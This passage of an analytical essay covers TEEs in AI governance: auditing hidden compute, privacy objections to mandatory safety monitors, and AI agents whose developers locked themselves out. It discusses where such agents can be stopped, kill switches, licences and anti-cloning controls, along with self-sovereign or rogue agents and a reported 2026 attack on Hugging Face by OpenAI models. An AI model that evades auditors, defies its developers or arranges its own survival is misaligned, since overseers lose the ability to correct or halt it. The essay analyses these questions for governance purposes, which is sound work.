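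A host can start a second confidential virtual machine without the safety checks, and an accurate attestation from the first would not reveal it. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. If the operator secretly used 1% of that capacity, it would reach 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days.

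Auditors could look for the missing capacity in several ways:

- They could compare the declared work with the data centre's electricity use and network traffic.
- They could ask a GPU for a quick calculation that needs the declared model's weights. If the GPU had something else in memory, it would answer too late.
- They could rerun a random sample of the declared work in a TEE and compare the results.

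GPU performance counters would be another useful source, but NVIDIA's confidential mode disables them. Gloria Z considers complete accounting an unsolved problem even for a known data centre.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, finding that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that all sides had checked and could use for private computations. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a design that does not rely on the AI chips' own attestations. Inspectors would record commitments to the network traffic, then choose random samples for the operator to explain in a secure environment.

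### Computers outside the scheme

None of this stops someone from running an open-weight model on their own computer, where no auditor would ask for an attestation and they could leave out the safety filters. Compulsory checks in data centres would therefore mainly restrict misuse that needs either a protected model more capable than the best open ones or more computing power than a private machine provides. Both restrictions could matter a great deal, but the checks might also push careful abusers towards private computers, where no AI company would receive even a safety signal.

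Another LessWrong commenter would like every new cutting-edge GPU to run only approved software, as an iPhone does. This would cover open-weight models on new chips, though not on GPUs people already own, and would remove the need to account for every calculation. It would also give whoever approved the software control over a large share of the world's computing. The commenter expects many people to find the idea politically extreme.

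*No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* warns that schemes for monitoring data centres could fail if developers learn to train models on scattered computers connected over the internet. It predicts that governments would respond with more invasive monitoring. If so, a scheme that starts out limited to data centres may later extend beyond them.

### A short step to surveillance

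One LessWrong commenter compares the proposal to privacy-preserving systems for keeping children off the internet. The commenter writes that governments that want to spy on everyone will take over such projects, however sincere the designers are, because there is "not much distance" between monitoring that preserves privacy and monitoring that destroys it. A second commenter would "kill it with fire", having watched companies use TEEs for decades to enforce copy protection against their own customers.

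The technical details support the objection. Once every request has to pass through a check, a government that wants to find dissidents only has to change the check's instructions.

The best reply in the thread is that most people's chats are less private now than they would be on a confidential service, even one with a safety check inside. Someone who uses an ordinary chatbot already shares personal details with a large company, and the commenter thinks only the fear of whistleblowers restrains its managers. This is a good argument for offering confidential services with safety checks, but a weaker one for making the checks compulsory, because a law would also apply to people who now use private services with no monitor, and they would lose that option.

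In a related criticism, Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, objects to AI companies scoring everything users do and sending the worst of it to human reviewers (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). He would instead monitor the models, by training narrow models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour and using them to check the general ones. He also runs Confer, a chatbot service whose conversations he says only the user can read.

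Monitoring models could help when a model attacks a company nobody told it to attack. It is less clear that monitoring would help when a model is behaving as designed and a person is using it to prepare a crime. The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice. Anthropic's investigators had to read what their models had been told before they could judge what the models did.

Users also have to trust any monitor that reads their conversations. Signed plans reduce the trust required, since the customer can see the monitor's rules and limit its output. But the customer who signs is usually a company, and its employees, or the patients whose records it holds, don't sign anything. On a consumer service, signing would probably mean accepting the terms of use, and someone who disagreed with the monitoring could only use a different service.

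### The comparison with end-to-end encryption

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to TEEs in messaging apps even without a government mandate. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) explain that end-to-end encryption gives mathematical guarantees that the company running the app can't read the messages. They are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the phone. But when a feature needs a company's server, the message has to leave the phone for processing, and they don't accept that a TEE resolves the conflict with those guarantees. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* reports on a research analysis that also found TEEs can't provide the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption.

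With end-to-end encryption, the server never has the key, so someone who takes over the server gets only scrambled text. With a TEE, the message is readable inside a machine that the company physically controls, so keeping it secret depends on the chip maker, the certification keys and all the code in the trusted computing base. A mistake in any of these can expose messages, as the flaws that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's service would have done if Meta had not fixed them.

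Supporters of TEEs have two main replies. The practical one, which Schneier includes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, is that a cloud service generally needs unencrypted data to do anything useful, and a TEE at least separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. *AI Assistants* notes that computing on encrypted data would match end-to-end encryption if it were practical. The other reply, in *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, is that Signal itself relies on TEEs to find out which of a user's contacts have the app. That shows respect for the technology, but the feature handles contact details, not message text.

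These replies show that a TEE is much better than an ordinary server, but it still isn't equivalent to end-to-end encryption, so the EFF is right about messaging apps. Adding AI to those apps can weaken protection that people already have, which is why the EFF wants AI kept out of encrypted conversations unless users opt in, and wants it to be easy to switch off. But with a chatbot, the model is one end of the conversation and has to read it, and most users have no stronger protection to lose.

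*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), a legal analysis of Meta's private chatbot mode in WhatsApp, notes that automated moderation continues inside the protected environment although Meta can't read the chats. A user might reasonably accept such moderation when talking to a chatbot but not in a private conversation with a friend, which further complicates the comparison between the two.

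### Changing the rules under a court order

Suppose a government ordered an AI company to search for something new. With Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring, the company couldn't change the plan alone, because the TEE would reject it without the customer's signature. Attestation would also expose a change to the program that enforces this rule. But there are other ways to comply with such an order, and some would be much harder to notice:

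| Who receives the order | What it could do | Whether users would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Keep readable copies before encrypting the records | Probably not, unless the model also runs in a TEE |
| The AI company and its customer | Sign a broader plan | The customer's managers would know, but its staff and clients might not |
| Whoever approves the software in a compulsory scheme | Add a new search to the safety check | Yes, if the change alters the measurement and someone compares it with a public log |
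| The chip maker | Certify a key for a fake TEE | Probably not |

A broader plan with both signatures could also apply to records that the company stored under the old plan, because the TEE's key belongs to the program and the chip, not to one plan. Customers could limit this by insisting on a deletion date, but the AI company would then lose evidence of slow attacks.

A public ledger of plans would help employees and clients, particularly if an independent group watched it and published every change. The ledger would have to show the substance of each plan, because readers could not tell from a new fingerprint alone that the company had started looking for members of a political party. But publishing the exact instructions would help attackers evade detection, so a company might publish only the general categories and ask an independent reviewer to confirm that the instructions fit them.

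Noticing a change helps users only if they have an alternative. A business that dislikes a new plan can refuse to sign and move to another provider. If the law required the same check on every large AI service, refusing would mean giving up those services or running a weaker model at home.

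## AI agents whose makers gave up access to them

Every monitoring scheme described so far relies on a company that runs the AI system and can be held responsible for it. A few developers have used TEEs to give up that role. They put an AI agent in a TEE, let it hold passwords or money that nobody else can access, and publish an attestation as evidence that they have no hidden access. Such agents are hard to read and steer, but that doesn't make them impossible to switch off, although several papers from 2026 describe them as impossible to stop.

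### TEE_HEE

On 29 October 2024, members of Nous Research, an AI company, and of Teleport and Flashbots, which work on blockchain technology, launched TEE_HEE, an agent that posted on X every half hour. It ran in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor. Only that machine held the passwords to the agent's X and email accounts and the key to its cryptocurrency wallet.

Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains that people who follow an AI account can't tell whether a person is writing or editing the posts. Truth Terminal, an AI persona that became famous on X that year, depended on a human operator who could have changed anything. A developer who promises not to interfere can't prove they have forgotten a password, so the group wanted evidence of an AI's independence that didn't rest on a promise.

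Just after the agent took sole control of the X account, the hardware issued the attestation, which included the account's name. Anyone who compared the attestation with the published code could conclude that the developers could no longer log in.

The attestation did not cover the language model. TEE_HEE sent its prompts to OpenRouter, and Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to run them faithfully. The attestation therefore showed that the program posted whatever OpenRouter returned, but not which model had written it. *truth of AI Agent*, a statement from Phala, whose Dstack software ran the agent, adds that outsiders could not yet rebuild the underlying system image exactly from its source.

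Thirty-four minutes after the announcement, someone created a memecoin (a joke cryptocurrency) called $TEE. According to Phala, its valuation reached $45 million, apparently within a day. That figure is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, not the amount people had invested. Phala said the attestation made it easy to verify that the coin had no link to the agent. The attestation could show that the agent's published code didn't issue the coin, but not what the developers did on their own computers. Nothing suggests that they were involved.

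The group meant the arrangement to last seven days. After that, the program would write the account passwords to a log, and the developers could take the account back or pass it to another AI. Nous Research's write-up dates from the launch and doesn't say whether this happened. The developers could have ended the experiment even during the seven days. The agent ran on a single machine, and they wrote that they could "simply pull the power plug".

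### Why builders want to lock themselves out

In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people who build, fund or study such agents. They also analysed ten recorded talks and panels, including one by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain.

The main reason builders gave was distrust of other people. Someone who holds the keys to an agent's wallet can sell its tokens and disappear. One developer said that buyers trust agents because "private keys are held by agents, not humans". Another argued that people who deposit money with an agent can rule out a back door only if the agent runs in a TEE and proves each decision. Some interviewees also valued an agent's ability to keep carrying out a group's spending policy while its members sleep or after they leave.

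Locking out the developer prevents one kind of fraud, but the language model still controls the agent and can make mistakes. In one project, outsiders convinced an agent that it owned a token it did not. The operator of an ordinary service would correct such an error, but a TEE that keeps out thieves also prevents anyone from fixing the agent. Hu and colleagues consider this the technology's central dilemma.

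The interviews also show that it is unsettled who is responsible for an agent. An agent is not a legal person, and several interviewees doubted that punishment could deter one. Hu and colleagues list the other candidates: the original developer, the people who run the machines, the holders of the agent's tokens, or nobody. One developer accepted legal responsibility for an agent even though somebody else had launched its coin, because "we control its liveliness". This is a sensible test, because whoever keeps an agent running can usually also stop it and is therefore responsible for deciding whether to do so.

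The builders also worried about shutting agents down. A developer at a cloud provider said it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has stopped for good. Another interviewee runs an app where agents publish posts that break the community's norms, and nobody can delete them.

The study is better evidence of what builders believe than of how their agents behave. The sample was small, many participants came through personal referrals, and most were developers or industry pioneers. People who had lost money to an agent might have given different answers.

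### What the agents did in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented case is Spore.fun, which started in 2024 on Phala's TEE servers. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token and pays for its computing from the proceeds. According to Phala, agents aim for a valuation of $500,000, which allows them to create offspring, and shut themselves down if they fail. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies the project as an experiment in artificial evolution. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) reports that Hu and Rong saw some lines survive in the market and others die out, agents exploit quirks of the platforms they used, and descendants come to behave differently from one another.

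Freysa, another well-known agent, controlled a prize fund and decided whether to pay it out to people who tried to persuade it. Hu and Rong (2026) point out in *Sovereign Agents* that humans could override its decisions only by persuading it, but that those decisions concerned only the prize.

Outside such cases, there seems to be less activity than the number of agents suggests. Many developers have registered agents under ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard that gives an agent a public identity and a reputation record. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026) examined these registrations and called early adoption "registration-heavy but operationally shallow". The standard doesn't require a TEE, so the finding is only indirect evidence about sealed agents.

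### Can anyone stop them?

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* states that none of the companies behind such an agent can see inside it or stop it. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) likewise describes agents with no human able to "reach in and stop them". Both cite Spore.fun as their example.

A developer told Hu and colleagues, however, that the Spore.fun team had added a kill switch that makes the server stop running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. Yet *Sovereign Agents*, which shares two authors with the interview study, says that even the original developers can't terminate the agents. Both statements could be true if the developers chose the rule but can't trigger it at will. Even then, the agents can be stopped. The rule is also a poor safety measure because it depends on an agent's popularity. It would shut down a harmless agent that nobody bought but leave a fraudulent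 one running while its token rose.

Allen and colleagues distinguish autonomy of intelligence, which concerns how an agent decides, from autonomy of execution, which concerns who can interfere with the program, and note that administrators can still shut down the servers. Several parties keep a lever of some kind:

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever runs the host | Switch off the machine or cut its network | They have to know which machine runs the agent, and a copy may exist elsewhere |
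| The cloud company | Close the account that rents the machine | The same |
| The account provider, such as X | Suspend the agent's account | The agent keeps running and keeps its wallet |
| The supplier of the model | Refuse the agent's requests | The agent may have another supplier or its own open-weight model |
| Whoever can update the code | Stop the agent or change what it does | They may need other people's approval, and some agents have no such person |

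Only the last lever lets anyone steer the agent. One developer in the study said that a single key holder, a group of key holders or a vote recorded on a blockchain could control updates. An agent that a single person can rewrite is hardly independent of its maker, so a user who relies on that independence should check which arrangement the agent uses.

The first four levers are blunt, but they work on most current agents. Any one of X, OpenRouter or whoever ran the machine could have silenced TEE_HEE. One interviewee said that most agents today "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access". He described one exception, an agent whose entire logic sits in blockchain contracts, which is hard to stop without pausing the whole network. Such an agent is hard to stop because many independent computers run the blockchain together, not because of a TEE.

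Hu and Rong also argue that networks of rented machines, such as Phala's, have no central platform that could remove an agent. But Phala banned the accounts involved in the mid-2026 attack on its customers' machines, so it could presumably ban an agent too.

*Sovereign Agents* makes a stronger argument about accountability. Hu and Rong examine the infrastructure beneath an agent, from undersea cables to the chip, and find that the party at each layer has a defensible reason not to answer for what happens above it. The owner of a rented machine, for example, can't know what a TEE on it is computing. Hu and Rong's *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026) adds the "incapacitation gap", in which the authorities know who is responsible but that person can't stop the system.

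Both problems are real, but the first is mostly about reading what is inside a TEE. A machine's owner can't obey an order to remove harmful content from a TEE, because that would require looking inside. Switching off a particular machine doesn't require this, but the authorities would still have to find the machine and reach its owner, who might be in another country. In the second case, the authorities could turn to the host when the maker has no control left.

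Shutting down an agent may also destroy the only copy of the key to its wallet. Nous Research designed TEE_HEE so that the wallet's key never left the TEE. If a similar agent had taken people's money, shutting it down without a backup of the key could make that money unrecoverable. This is another reason to disconnect a machine from the network before shutting it down.

### Time limits and emergency controls

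TEE_HEE's seven-day limit ended the developers' exclusion, but it did not require the agent to stop. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a stricter kind of limit, in which a device runs only while it has a valid licence with a fixed computing budget. It works at two speeds:

- A governance process decides from time to time, online, whether to issue a new licence and how large its budget should be.
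- The chip counts each use of the model against the budget, without needing a connection, and halts when the budget runs out or the licence expires. The hardware also sets a maximum that no licence can exceed.

An AI agent with an expiring licence stops unless someone renews it. This is safer than an ordinary kill switch when the agent's makers have lost interest or can't agree, because a kill switch requires someone to notice a problem and reach the agent in time. But a late renewal would also stop a useful service. The scheme is still a proposal, and it depends on AI chips that enforce the limit themselves.

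Interviewees in *Trustless Autonomy* suggested letting human "counsellors" veto unusual or risky actions, or letting a group of people jointly sign an order to freeze an agent. Developers have to include such emergency controls from the start because they can't add them after giving up access.

A kill switch does not always defeat the purpose of these agents, although Hu and colleagues object that it does because it leaves humans in control. A control that could only halt the agent would have served Nous Research's purpose, because the developers still could not have written its posts. Attestation would make such a control easier to accept, because outsiders could check the published code to see what the control does and whose signatures it needs.

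The objection is stronger when an agent holds other people's money. Anyone who can freeze the agent can also block withdrawals, perhaps to extort a payment. Requiring signatures from several independent people would reduce that risk but slow the response in an emergency. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, keeps a human as the final authority over the agent's money. That suits an agent working for a particular person or company, but it gives up the independence that many builders in the study wanted.

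### Protection against copying

Stopping an agent achieves little if a second copy is running elsewhere. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) presents TALOS, a system for moving a running program from one SGX machine to another. Both machines check that the program is genuine and unaltered throughout the move. The system protects against three things:

- cloning, in which two copies run at once
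- forking, in which copies continue separately from the same saved state
- rollback, in which someone returns the program to an earlier state

Rollback matters especially for time limits, because an agent restored to its first day might begin its seven days again. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) recommends limiting a program to a single instance to defend against covert large-scale use of AI models. Hardware is one of four layers in Gomes's scheme, along with software monitoring, audits and legal liability for platforms that host unattested systems.

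TALOS addresses part of the cloud developer's worry about proving that an agent has stopped for good. If the hardware allows only one instance, stopping that instance is stronger evidence that the agent is gone. But TALOS protects SGX programs in general and was not designed to govern AI agents. It also can't stop someone from launching the same public code as a new agent, and Hu and Rong stress that anyone can redeploy an open-source agent after a takedown. The new agent would, however, lack the old one's accounts, money and reputation, which give such an agent much of its influence.

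### Agents that nobody sealed on purpose

In the Nous Research and Spore.fun projects, people chose to put the agents in TEEs and wrote the agents' rules. Some researchers worry about an AI system arranging its own survival. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that can pay for and extend its own operation without human involvement, and calls it a near-term possibility.

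Hyperdimensional's 2026 commentary *on the loose* distinguishes sovereign agents from rogue ones, although it expects some future agents to be both. An agent could pay its own bills and behave well, or defy its developers while depending entirely on their servers. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were closer to the second kind. According to the commentary, they did not copy their weights or try to obtain their own computing power. Spore.fun's agents are closer to the first kind, since they earn money to pay for their computing under rules that people gave them.

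As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an AI system escaping its developers, moving itself into a TEE and paying to stay there. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but say researchers still need to establish which of these threats are realistic. Such an agent would have no time limit or freeze order written into its code, so stopping it would depend on a host, cloud company or model supplier recognising it from its traffic, payments or requests.
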